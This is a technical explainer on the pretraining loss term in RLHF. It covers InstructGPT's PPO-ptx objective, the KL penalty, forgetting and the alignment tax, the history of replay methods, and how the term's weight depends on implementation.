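# The pretraining loss term in reinforcement learning from human feedback

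## How preference training can displace what a model learned before

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a general language model into an assistant, using people's comparisons of its answers. Most of the training objective pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Some versions add a pretraining term, which rewards the model for still assigning high probability to ordinary text of the kind it first learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term with InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of assistants built on GPT-3. RLHF had made the models more useful to customers but had lowered their scores on several standard language tests, and adding the term reversed most of the decline.

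### From predicting text to pleasing people

GPT-3 and its successors begin as predictors of text. During pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each batch they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products shrink quickly, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This is the log-likelihood:

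$$\log P_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position t. For example, given the words "The Danube flows into the", a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "Black", then 0.8 to "Sea", then 0.25 to the full stop. The continuation has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Values closer to zero mean better prediction. If later training lowers the probability of "Black" to 0.05 and leaves the other two unchanged, the log-likelihood drops to −4.61. Training code usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the same quantity with its sign reversed.

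A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the fact, but the later training changed the text around it.

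Getting from one kind of output to the other classically takes three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example answers. OpenAI's contractors wrote such answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The second step produces a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single score for a prompt and an answer. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and training fitted the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. A one-point difference corresponds to a person preferring the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

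The third step is reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model generates an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. PPO then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse, while limiting how much any one update can change the model. In this step, the model learns only from scores on its own answers, not from answers written by people.

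A reward model only approximates human preferences, so optimizing against it for long enough will produce answers that score well and read badly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the model produces nonsensical text that exploits the reward model's errors, and credits Jaques and colleagues (2019) with proposing what has become the standard defence. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model's answers drift from the copy's. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and weight it in the objective by a coefficient β. In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the SFT model and the penalty applies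 to each token. If the model in training gives a token it has generated a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the log-probabilities differ by 0.69, and the reward falls by 0.69β.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

All of a model's abilities share one set of weights, so an update that improves its advertising slogans also slightly changes the weights it uses to translate into French. The reward doesn't correct for this, because it depends only on answers to the prompts in the training set. An ability that none of those prompts call on can therefore decay without lowering the reward.

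OpenAI's prompts came largely from its customers and were unevenly spread across tasks. Of the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation, 11.2% for brainstorming, and 2.6% for answers drawn from a supplied text. Translation had no separate category, and over 96% of the data was in English. The KL penalty has part of the same gap in coverage, because developers compute it on the answers to those same prompts.

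Forgetting is the loss, during later training, of an ability that a model showed earlier. It does not seem to require large changes in the model's weights. In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) projected their models' weights onto a plane and found that the fine-tuned models were very close to their pretrained versions. When they projected the models' outputs in the same way, the two were far apart. A two-dimensional projection is rough evidence, but the result fits the general view that similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour.

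A model can get worse at predicting old text without losing a skill, though, so one has to test the skill itself. He et al. found that their models became much worse at predicting news articles as they fine-tuned them on conversations, but pointed out that this is harmless if the models lose nothing useful for conversation. The amount of forgetting also depends on the kind of training. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that forgetting rises with the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the start than SFT does because it trains on the model's own outputs. Some of what an RLHF model has lost by the end may therefore have been lost during SFT.

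Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall below GPT-3's on four kinds of task:

- SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages
- DROP, whose passage questions often need counting or arithmetic
- HellaSwag, which asks for the plausible continuation of a description
- translation from French into English

They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance on other tasks from training a model to behave as people want. They worried that if the aligned model was worse at tasks people care about, people would have a reason to use the unaligned one, and developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax at all. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed, so lost ability was a more plausible deterrent than the added computation.

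How much the alignment tax matters depends on whether the tests resemble real use. Ouyang and colleagues argue in the same paper that public language datasets do not reflect how their customers used the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. A drop on SQuAD may therefore have mattered little to most of those customers. The argument from incentives is stronger for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot know in advance which neglected ability someone will need.

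### Two meanings of displacement, three of factual accuracy

Writers on preference training use "displacement" for two different events. One is the loss of pretrained abilities just described, for which "forgetting" is the clearer word. The other is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers themselves become less likely. It arises in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), where developers train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO's loss improves as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises. If the preferred answer falls from a probability of 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss improves, even though the model is now half as likely to give the preferred answer.

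The distinction matters because both remedies can take the form of a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which developers can add to either kind of training. An NLL term computed on pretraining text is meant to reduce forgetting. If the term is computed on the preferred answers instead, it keeps their probability from falling but doesn't train the model to retain its French or arithmetic.

"Factual accuracy" also needs care, since the term can refer to at least three different abilities. The first is closed-book recall, which means answering a factual question, such as which sea the Danube flows into, from what the model has stored, with no source text in the prompt. The second is faithfulness to a supplied text. A model summarising a contract should add nothing that the contract does not contain, and it can do this well while knowing nothing about contract law. The third is avoiding common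 falsehoods. TruthfulQA, a benchmark for this ability, asks questions on which many people hold a mistaken belief, and a model that has absorbed the belief from its training text will tend to repeat it.

Ouyang and colleagues measured faithfulness and the avoidance of falsehoods, but acknowledged that these capture only a small part of truthfulness. On tasks where the answer should stay within the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Neither result measures how many ordinary facts the model can still recall. A model could even become more truthful by TruthfulQA's measure while recalling less, because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, though uninformative. The PPO models tended to give that answer when the prompt told them to use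 it if unsure.

### Mixed objectives before 2022

The pretraining term adds a likelihood objective on pretraining text to the reward for good answers. Both objectives had precedents, though not always with the same aims.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early case of combining likelihood and reward in one formula. Google trained a model by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined it on the expected reward plus 0.017 times the likelihood objective. The reward measured overlap with a human translation, counted in runs of one to four tokens. Both objectives used the same sentence pairs, and the stated purpose of keeping the likelihood was to stabilise training.

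The refinement raised BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality, from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French, but on English to German BLEU went from 24.67 to 24.60. On 500 English to French examples, human raters gave a combined system of eight unrefined models 4.46 out of 6 and a combined system of eight refined models 4.44. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. These results show an optimised score rising while people noticed no improvement, but they cannot isolate what the likelihood part contributed, because they only compare refined models with unrefined ones.

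In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues added a language-modelling loss when fine-tuning OpenAI's first GPT model. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* describes how they trained the model on labelled tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and included the next-token objective with a weight of 0.5. The formula closely resembles the later pretraining term, but they computed the extra loss on the task's own sentences rather than on the books used in pretraining. They wanted better generalisation and faster convergence, and did not present the loss as a guard against forgetting.

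Even by that measure, the benefit of the extra loss was doubtful. The average score over eight tasks was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it. Radford and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that it helped on larger datasets and hurt on smaller ones, but it raised the score on RTE, which has only 2,490 examples, by 1.6 points.

Training again on old data has a separate, older history in research on neural networks that learn one task after another. In a 1995 paper on catastrophic forgetting, Robins discussed rehearsal, in which the network trains on earlier examples alongside new ones, and pseudo-rehearsal, which uses artificial examples when the originals are gone. These methods are now generally called replay.

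Tianxing He and colleagues applied replay to language models in a method they called mix-review. They likened it to pseudo-rehearsal but noted that they still had the pretraining data, which makes it closer to plain rehearsal. They pretrained a model on 2.7 billion words of news and fine-tuned it on three collections of dialogue, adding a new random sample of the news text in each pass. With 100,000 dialogue utterances, a mixing ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the first pass would include 400,000 news sentences and the second 360,000. The objective is the fine-tuning loss plus the pretraining loss multiplied by the mixing ratio. Replacing the fine-tuning loss with a learned reward gives an objective close to the one OpenAI used three years later.

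Their knowledge test was close to closed-book recall. They prompted the models about 365 trending search terms from 2016, such as "Deadpool", and scored the outputs by word overlap with a reference description. The pretrained model scored 0.347. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dailydialog, a set of everyday conversations, lowered the score to 0.162. The score was 0.261 with mix-review and 0.226 with a penalty on moving the weights away from their pretrained values. People who chatted with the models gave them knowledge ratings of 2.82 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.18 with the weight penalty and 3.40 with mix-review.

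These figures probably overstate how much replay preserved, because the pretrained model got news-style prompts while the fine-tuned models got conversational ones. For one dataset, a corpus of film dialogue, He and colleagues report results with both styles for every model. With conversational prompts, mix-review scored 0.396, well above the pretrained model's 0.245. With news-style prompts, it scored 0.212, barely above ordinary fine-tuning at 0.207 and far below the pretrained model at 0.347. On this measure, replay helped the model talk about the news in conversation but did almost nothing for its ability to write about the same topics in a news style.

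## The combined objective and one training step

Mix-review combined two next-token losses, whereas InstructGPT's objective combines a log-likelihood with a reward. The log-likelihood and the reward have different units and are used differently to update the model's weights, so the effect of the pretraining term depends on details of the training code that a short formula doesn't show.

Ouyang and colleagues give the objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, as Equation 2 of the InstructGPT paper. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

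$$J(\phi) = E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big] + \gamma\, E_{z\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

The first pair of brackets concerns answers to customers' prompts. Here x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by the model in training, and E is an average over many such pairs. The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses the next action, which for a language model is the next token. The policy's weights are φ. The letter θ, which stood for a language model's weights in the earlier log-likelihood formula, now stands for the reward model's weights, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives the answer. OpenAI shifted these scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

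The KL penalty is β times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy gives an answer a log-probability of −12 and the reference gives it −16, the difference is 4, and with β at 0.02 the penalty lowers the score by 0.08. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this difference is the KL divergence between the two models. OpenAI labels the reference "SFT", which is slightly misleading. The reference is the model from which reinforcement learning started, while OpenAI trained the SFT model in its published comparisons separately, for 16 epochs (passes through the data).

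In the pretraining term, z is a passage from D, GPT-3's training data, with no prompt and no answer, and $\log \pi_\phi(z)$ is the passage's log-likelihood. The term uses neither the reward model nor the reference model. OpenAI calls the method "PPO" when γ is zero, which removes the term, and "PPO-ptx" when γ is above zero. Much of the reinforcement-learning literature uses γ for the discount on later rewards. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, avoid the clash by writing the weight of the pretraining term as $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$.

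### How each part reaches the weights

A training step needs a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to raise the objective. The pretraining term can be differentiated directly, as in pretraining. The reward is harder to handle because the reward model scores a finished answer, which the policy produced by random sampling. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO address this by changing the probability of the sampled tokens in proportion to how well the answer scored.

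A separate network, the value function, predicts the reward at each point in the answer. The advantage $\hat{A}$, which measures how well the answer did, is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the answer above scores 1.5, the KL penalty reduces that to 1.42. If the value function had predicted 1.0, the advantage is roughly 0.42, and training makes the answer's tokens more likely. If it had predicted 2.0, the advantage would be roughly −0.58, and training would make those tokens less likely.

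Combining the policy gradient as Zheng and colleagues set it out with the gradient of the pretraining term gives, for N answers and M passages,

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \hat{A}_{i,t}\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z_j)$$

where $\nabla_\phi$ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. Both halves adjust the log-probability of some text. On the left, the text is the policy's own, and the multiplier can be positive or negative. On the right, people wrote most of the text, and the multiplier is always γ. A passage full of errors therefore gets the same push as a good one.

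PPO then clips the left half to prevent large steps. It takes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer, and removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range. OpenAI used a limit of 0.2, so if a token had a probability of 0.30 at the time of sampling, PPO removes the incentive to raise it further once it reaches 0.36. In the combined formula that Zheng and colleagues use, the pretraining term is outside this clipping, so only γ and the learning rate (the overall step size) limit its effect.

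### One update

An episode, in OpenAI's usage, is one prompt and one answer. Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The policy answers 512 customer prompts, sampling each token according to its probability. OpenAI dropped prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and capped answers at the same length.
2. The reward model scores each answer. The training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token and uses the value function's predictions to compute the advantages. It applies no discount, so a reward at the end of an answer counts in full for the first token.
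3. The code splits the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64.
4. For one minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient on the 64 answers and puts it in a buffer.
5. It then computes the next-token gradient on a set of pretraining passages, multiplies it by γ, and adds the result to the same buffer.
6. The optimiser, a standard algorithm called Adam, changes the weights once, using the sum.

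Steps 4 to 6 repeat for the other seven minibatches, and then the policy generates new answers. Both gradients go into the buffer before the weights change, so the model takes one combined step instead of alternating between a step towards reward and a step back towards the pretraining text. Where the two gradients push a weight in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and where the pretraining gradient is close to zero, the reward gradient almost entirely determines how the weight changes.

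Each answer contributes to only one update. By the time training reaches the eighth minibatch, seven updates have already changed the policy since it generated the answers in that minibatch, partly through the pretraining gradient. The pretraining term can therefore push some tokens' probability ratios closer to PPO's clipping limit before PPO has trained on those tokens.

### The InstructGPT recipe

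OpenAI used the same main settings for its models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights).

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| KL penalty weight, β | 0.02 |
| Pretraining term weight, γ | 27.8 |
| Episodes | 256,000, on about 31,000 different prompts |
| Batch and minibatch | 512 and 64 episodes |
| Pretraining examples | 8 per episode |
| PPO clipping limit | 0.2 |
| Reward model and value function | 6 billion parameters each |

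These figures imply about 500 cycles and 4,000 weight updates, with each prompt used about eight times. OpenAI chose 27.8 by trying a range of values and comparing benchmark scores with reward. It chose the batch size by human evaluation of the 1.3B model, where 512 beat 64, 128, 256 and 1,024. A minibatch of 32 was slightly better than 64, but 64 made better use of the hardware. On the same model, training beyond 256,000 episodes did not help.

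OpenAI began mixing in pretraining data before reinforcement learning. To make the starting model, it fine-tuned GPT-3 for two epochs on the contractors' example answers with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and chose a learning rate that gave low loss on both kinds of text. Ouyang and colleagues also tried one epoch, and pretraining shares of zero and 50%. They report that only the 10% setting stood out in human ratings, but that PPO's performance did not seem sensitive to the choice, so the evidence for 10% is weak. From their description, PPO alone appears to have started from the same kind of model. If so, comparing PPO with PPO-ptx measures only what the pretraining term adds during reinforcement learning, not what the earlier mixing preserved.

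The term also made training more stable. Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates between 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ for the two smaller models. Every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged without pretraining data, and adding the data made results less sensitive to the learning rate. The researchers did not isolate the cause. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a large pretraining gradient also shrinks the step that the reward can cause. Some of the added stability may come from these smaller steps, regardless of what the pretraining text contains.

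### How much old text the model sees

Eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 episodes make about 2.05 million examples. InstructGPT's models can process about 2,000 tokens at once, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the exact limit as 2,048. The pretraining term therefore covers at most 4.2 billion tokens. The same paper reports that every GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens, so these examples amount to at most 1.4% of the original training.

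That is too little to repeat most of the model's pretraining data. English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens of GPT-3's dataset and 3% of its training mix, and training passed over it 3.4 times. If OpenAI kept the same mix for the pretraining term, replay included at most about 126 million Wikipedia tokens, or one in 24. A fact that appears in only a few articles would probably not come up. The term could then protect that fact only indirectly, by keeping weights that many passages share close to their old values.

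Most of the text in each update, however, is pretraining text, even though the purpose of the stage is to learn from rewards. An answer has at most about 1,000 tokens, while eight full-length pretraining passages have more than 16,000.

The published compute figures also suggest that the pretraining term could account for most of the computation in InstructGPT's final stage. The 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train, while the PPO-ptx model of the same size took 60. At GPT-3's compute per token, 4.2 billion pretraining tokens would take about 51 petaflop/s-days. This estimate is an upper limit, because shorter passages would take less.

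Ouyang and colleagues report that using eight pretraining examples per episode only doubled training time. This is probably because a model has to generate an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle, but can process all the tokens of an existing passage in parallel.

PPO for language models already requires four models in memory, as Zheng and colleagues note: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the reference model. The pretraining term does not add a fifth, but it does require suitable text, which is easy to get for a developer that pretrained its own model and harder for a team that downloaded only the weights.

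### The data ratio

Ouyang and colleagues varied the number of pretraining examples per episode while holding γ constant. The token counts below are upper limits, calculated as if every passage were full length and the passages were spread evenly over the updates.

| Examples per episode | Pretraining tokens per update | Pretraining tokens in total | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 million | 2.1 billion | Loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training |
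| 8 | 1.0 million | 4.2 billion | Training time doubled; OpenAI chose this setting |
| 32 | 4.2 million | 16.8 billion | Better human ratings in preliminary tests; training took several times longer |

At a ratio of 4, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text, even though the objective rewarded it for predicting that text well. Ouyang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by the quality of the gradient estimate. Using more passages gives a less noisy estimate of the direction that would help on pretraining text as a whole. If the code averages over passages, as the formula above does, doubling their number cuts the random error by a factor of about 1.4 and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Increasing γ multiplies both the expected pretraining gradient and its noise by the same factor.

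For comparison, OpenAI trained the 1.3B GPT-3 model with batches of 1 million tokens and the 175B model with batches of 3.2 million, using measurements of gradient noise to guide its choice of batch size. At a ratio of 8, each InstructGPT update could therefore use about as much pretraining text as an update of the original 1.3B model, but only about a third as much as an update of the 175B model. The best ratio may well depend on model size, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report the ablation by size.

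OpenAI describes a ratio of 8 as a middle ground between training speed and loss on pretraining text. A ratio of 32 received better ratings in preliminary experiments, but OpenAI gives no scores for them, so the size of the possible gain is unknown. InstructGPT's published results reflect a setting that OpenAI chose partly for training speed, and they do not establish the most that the pretraining loss term could preserve.

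### Why γ does not transfer between codebases

The effect of the pretraining weight depends on how the code scales each half of the objective, so a weight of 27.8 does not mean that the pretraining text counts almost 28 times as much as the reward.

Token counts make the largest difference. Equation 2 contains the log-likelihood of a whole passage, which is a sum over its tokens, but training code often averages over tokens instead. If the code followed the equation literally with 2,048-token passages, raising the average log-probability per token by just 0.01 would count as much as 27.8 × 0.01 × 2,048, or about 569, points of reward. A one-point gap in reward already reflects a clear preference, so the reward would hardly matter. OpenAI's code therefore probably averaged over tokens at some stage.

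The PPO half can also be summed or averaged over tokens. Suppose a codebase averages over tokens in both halves, with 100-token answers and 2,048-token pretraining passages. Setting γ to 27.8 in that code is equivalent to setting it to 27.8 × 100 / 2,048, or about 1.4, in Equation 2 as written. If the code averages over tokens only in the passages, the equivalent is about 0.014. Two teams can therefore report the same coefficient but weight the pretraining text very differently.

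The scale of the rewards also affects the balance between the terms. If a new reward model gives scores with twice the spread, the PPO gradient doubles, and both γ and β have to double to keep the old balance. Adding a constant to every reward has little effect, because the value function learns to predict the constant and the advantage subtracts it.

Zheng and colleagues, a group from Fudan University and ByteDance, show how far an implementation can depart from raw rewards. They worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and compared many ways of keeping PPO stable. One of them replaces each reward with

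$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and δ is the largest value allowed in either direction. With δ at 0.3, one of the settings they tried, an answer three standard deviations better than average earns no more than one that is 0.3 better. The limit weakens the pull of the reward and leaves the pretraining term as strong as before, so the same coefficient gives old text more relative influence.

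Some implementations also normalise the advantages within each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Without normalisation, the PPO gradient tends to shrink as the policy's answers become more alike in quality, so a fixed γ gradually gives pretraining text a larger share of each update. Normalisation largely prevents this shift by keeping the advantages at the same typical size throughout training.

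Zheng and colleagues recommend a recipe called PPO-max, which normalises and clips the rewards, subtracts a KL penalty, and adds a language-modelling loss on pretraining data to reduce the alignment tax. Their paper is not entirely consistent about the pretraining loss, because its results compare PPO-max with PPO-ptx as if they were separate methods. Because PPO-max normalises first, it subtracts the KL penalty from a reward in units of standard deviations, while InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward model's own score. The KL weight β of 0.05 that Zheng and colleagues used in their KL experiments is therefore not directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.02.

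A team that moves the pretraining term into new code has to tune γ again. It can measure the sizes of the two gradients separately before adding them, and track the loss on held-out pretraining text. If that loss rises, the model is getting worse at predicting such text, but OpenAI's experiments with the data ratio suggest that the remedy may be more pretraining passages per update rather than a larger γ.

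## Why a stronger KL penalty is not a substitute

InstructGPT's objective already includes a KL penalty to limit drift, and strengthening it could avoid the need for the pretraining term, which doubled OpenAI's training time. But when OpenAI raised the penalty's coefficient, β, the reward fell and the model did not fully regain the lost abilities. The two terms are computed on different text, so a model can stay close to the reference model on customers' prompts and still lose abilities that those prompts don't require.

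### Two divergences on two kinds of text

KL divergence is not symmetric. For two distributions p and q, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = E_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big]$$

and the average runs over samples from p, so swapping p and q gives a different quantity. If p is a fixed body of text and q is the model, researchers call it the forward KL. If p is the model, they call it the reverse KL.

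The pretraining term is a forward KL with a constant left out. Write $p_D$ for the distribution that the pretraining passages come from. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_D\,\|\,\pi_\phi) = E_{z\sim D}\big[\log p_D(z)\big] - E_{z\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

The first part depends only on the text, so changing the model's weights doesn't affect it. The second part is the average log-likelihood that γ multiplies in InstructGPT's objective. Raising the log-likelihood by 0.1 therefore lowers the forward KL by exactly 0.1, so maximising the log-likelihood minimises the forward KL.

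*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step for text that a frozen copy of the model generated. On such text, the divergence is zero until the model changes, so the loss only pulls the model back to where it started. OpenAI's passages are mostly human text, which no model predicts perfectly, so the pretraining term can keep changing a model that has forgotten nothing.

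The KL penalty runs in the other direction. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, write it as an average over the prompts used in reinforcement learning:

$$\beta\, E_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here μ is the distribution of those prompts. The model in training is the first argument of the divergence, so this is a reverse KL, and developers estimate it from the model's own answers.

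The direction of the KL affects how much it grows when a behaviour disappears. Suppose the reference model answers a certain prompt in English half the time and in French half the time, and the trained model answers in English 99% of the time. The forward KL, from the reference to the trained model, is 1.61, and the reverse KL is 0.64. If French then falls to one answer in a million, the forward KL rises to 6.2, but the reverse KL only reaches 0.69, which is its limit in this example. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for abandoning French on this prompt is at most 0.014 points of reward. The reverse KL stays small because it averages over the trained model's own answers, and hardly any of those are now in French.

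The choice of text matters more than the direction. If μ contains no translation prompts, the model could lose its French completely without changing its answers to any prompt in μ, and the penalty would be zero. Phan and colleagues similarly note that in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, developers compute the KL penalty on the current task, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps broader knowledge.

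The pretraining term is not a substitute for the KL penalty either. Pretraining passages contain few answers to customers' requests, so the term does little to stop a model from producing nonsense that the reward model overrates.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the problem. It has two tasks. On the rewarded task, it chooses between an answer that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0. On the old task, it predicts the next token of some pretraining text. The logit (log odds) of the rewarded answer is a + b, and that of the correct token on the old task is 2 − b. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a logit s into a probability.

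Both weights start at zero, so the model gives the rewarded answer 50% of the time and assigns the right token a probability of 88%. We assume that this token follows 88% of the time in the pretraining text, so the starting model predicts as well as possible. The starting model is also the reference model for the KL penalty.

Let s = a + b. Without a pretraining term, the objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and its slope is

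$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = \sigma(s)\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,(1-\beta s)$$

The slope reaches zero at s = 1/β. Since a and b enter only through their sum, the slope is the same for both, and gradient training from zero raises them equally. With β at 0.02, the sum can rise to 50, or 25 for each weight. The logit on the old task is then 2 − 25 = −23, and the right token's probability is about one in ten billion.

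| Training objective | a | b | Rewarded task | Old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| β = 0.02 | 25 | 25 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| β = 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 99% | 38% |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| β = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 85% |
| β = 0.02 with a pretraining term | 50 | 0 | almost 100% | 88% |

Training would settle at these points if it ran forever. With β at 0.02, the slope becomes tiny long before the sum reaches 50, so a real run would stop earlier. Stopping earlier would not preserve the old task, which is already down to 38% when the rewarded task reaches 99%.

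Raising β to 2 preserves most of the model's performance on the old task, but the model then learns little of the rewarded task. It still loses three percentage points on the old task, because any progress on the rewarded task changes b.

Every pair of weights with the same sum gets the same reward and the same penalty. For example, a = 50 and b = 0 scores the same as a = 25 and b = 25, even though the first pair would leave the old task untouched. The KL penalty limits how large the sum can get but doesn't affect how training splits it between a and b, so a stronger penalty stops training sooner along the same path.

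The pretraining term does affect the split. It adds γ times the average log-likelihood on the old task, whose slope with respect to b is

$$-\gamma\,\big(0.88 - \sigma(2-b)\big)$$

This is zero at b = 0 and negative when b is positive, so it pushes b back down. The slopes for a and b are now both zero only at a = 50 and b = 0, where the model gets the full gain on the rewarded task and no loss on the old one.

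Performance on the old task can still dip during training. The reward gradient on b is never larger than 0.25. With γ at 10 and small training steps, the pretraining gradient balances it before performance on the old task has fallen by more than 2.5 percentage points. As the model masters the rewarded task, the reward gradient shrinks and b returns to zero.

All this depends on the model having spare capacity to learn the new task without disturbing the old one. Here the weight a provides that capacity. Without a, both tasks would depend on b alone and would conflict directly. Training would then settle at about 76% on the rewarded task and 70% on the old one, with β at 0.02 and γ at 1. A larger γ would improve performance on the old task but reduce it on the new one.

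Marek and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models that they trained on English and Spanish text. One model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on text it had generated, its Spanish improved and its English did not get worse. Another model, with 6 million parameters, was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse. Such a model has already used most of its storage capacity, which other researchers estimate at two to four bits per parameter in modern language models.

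By this measure, InstructGPT's models had plenty of spare capacity. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to 1.7 per parameter for the 175B model and about 230 for the 1.3B model. Marek and colleagues note that developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and a pretraining term may protect those models less well. Tokens per parameter is only a rough guide, though, and a threshold from a 6-million-parameter model in supervised fine-tuning is unlikely to hold exactly for RLHF.

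### OpenAI's test of a larger β

Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty on their 1.3B model. They set γ to zero and tried a range of values for β, up to 2.0, which is 100 times their default. They used the original GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the model from which reinforcement learning started. This should have favoured the KL penalty, because they wanted to recover GPT-3's benchmark scores.

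Even with a KL coefficient of 2.0, scores on the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with the starting model as the reference. A large enough pretraining term, by contrast, reversed the declines on both tests with little reduction in reward. They conclude that the pretraining data is critical for maintaining the model's capabilities.

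The reward drops because a strong penalty for differing from GPT-3 on customers' prompts trains the model back towards continuing the text instead of answering, the behavior RLHF was supposed to change. The incomplete recovery is consistent with the two-weight model, in which the old task also remains a little below its starting level at β = 2.

The experiment covers one small model and two benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues plot the results without giving the scores. It is good evidence that a larger β was a poor tradeoff for InstructGPT, but it does not show that every RLHF run needs a pretraining term. Alibaba's Qwen team, for instance, later reported that the KL penalty was enough on benchmarks outside code and mathematics.

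Other evidence seems to favour the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a relation between forgetting and the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. If that divergence reliably predicts forgetting, penalising it should reduce forgetting. It does so in the two-weight model, where a higher β always means less forgetting of the old task.

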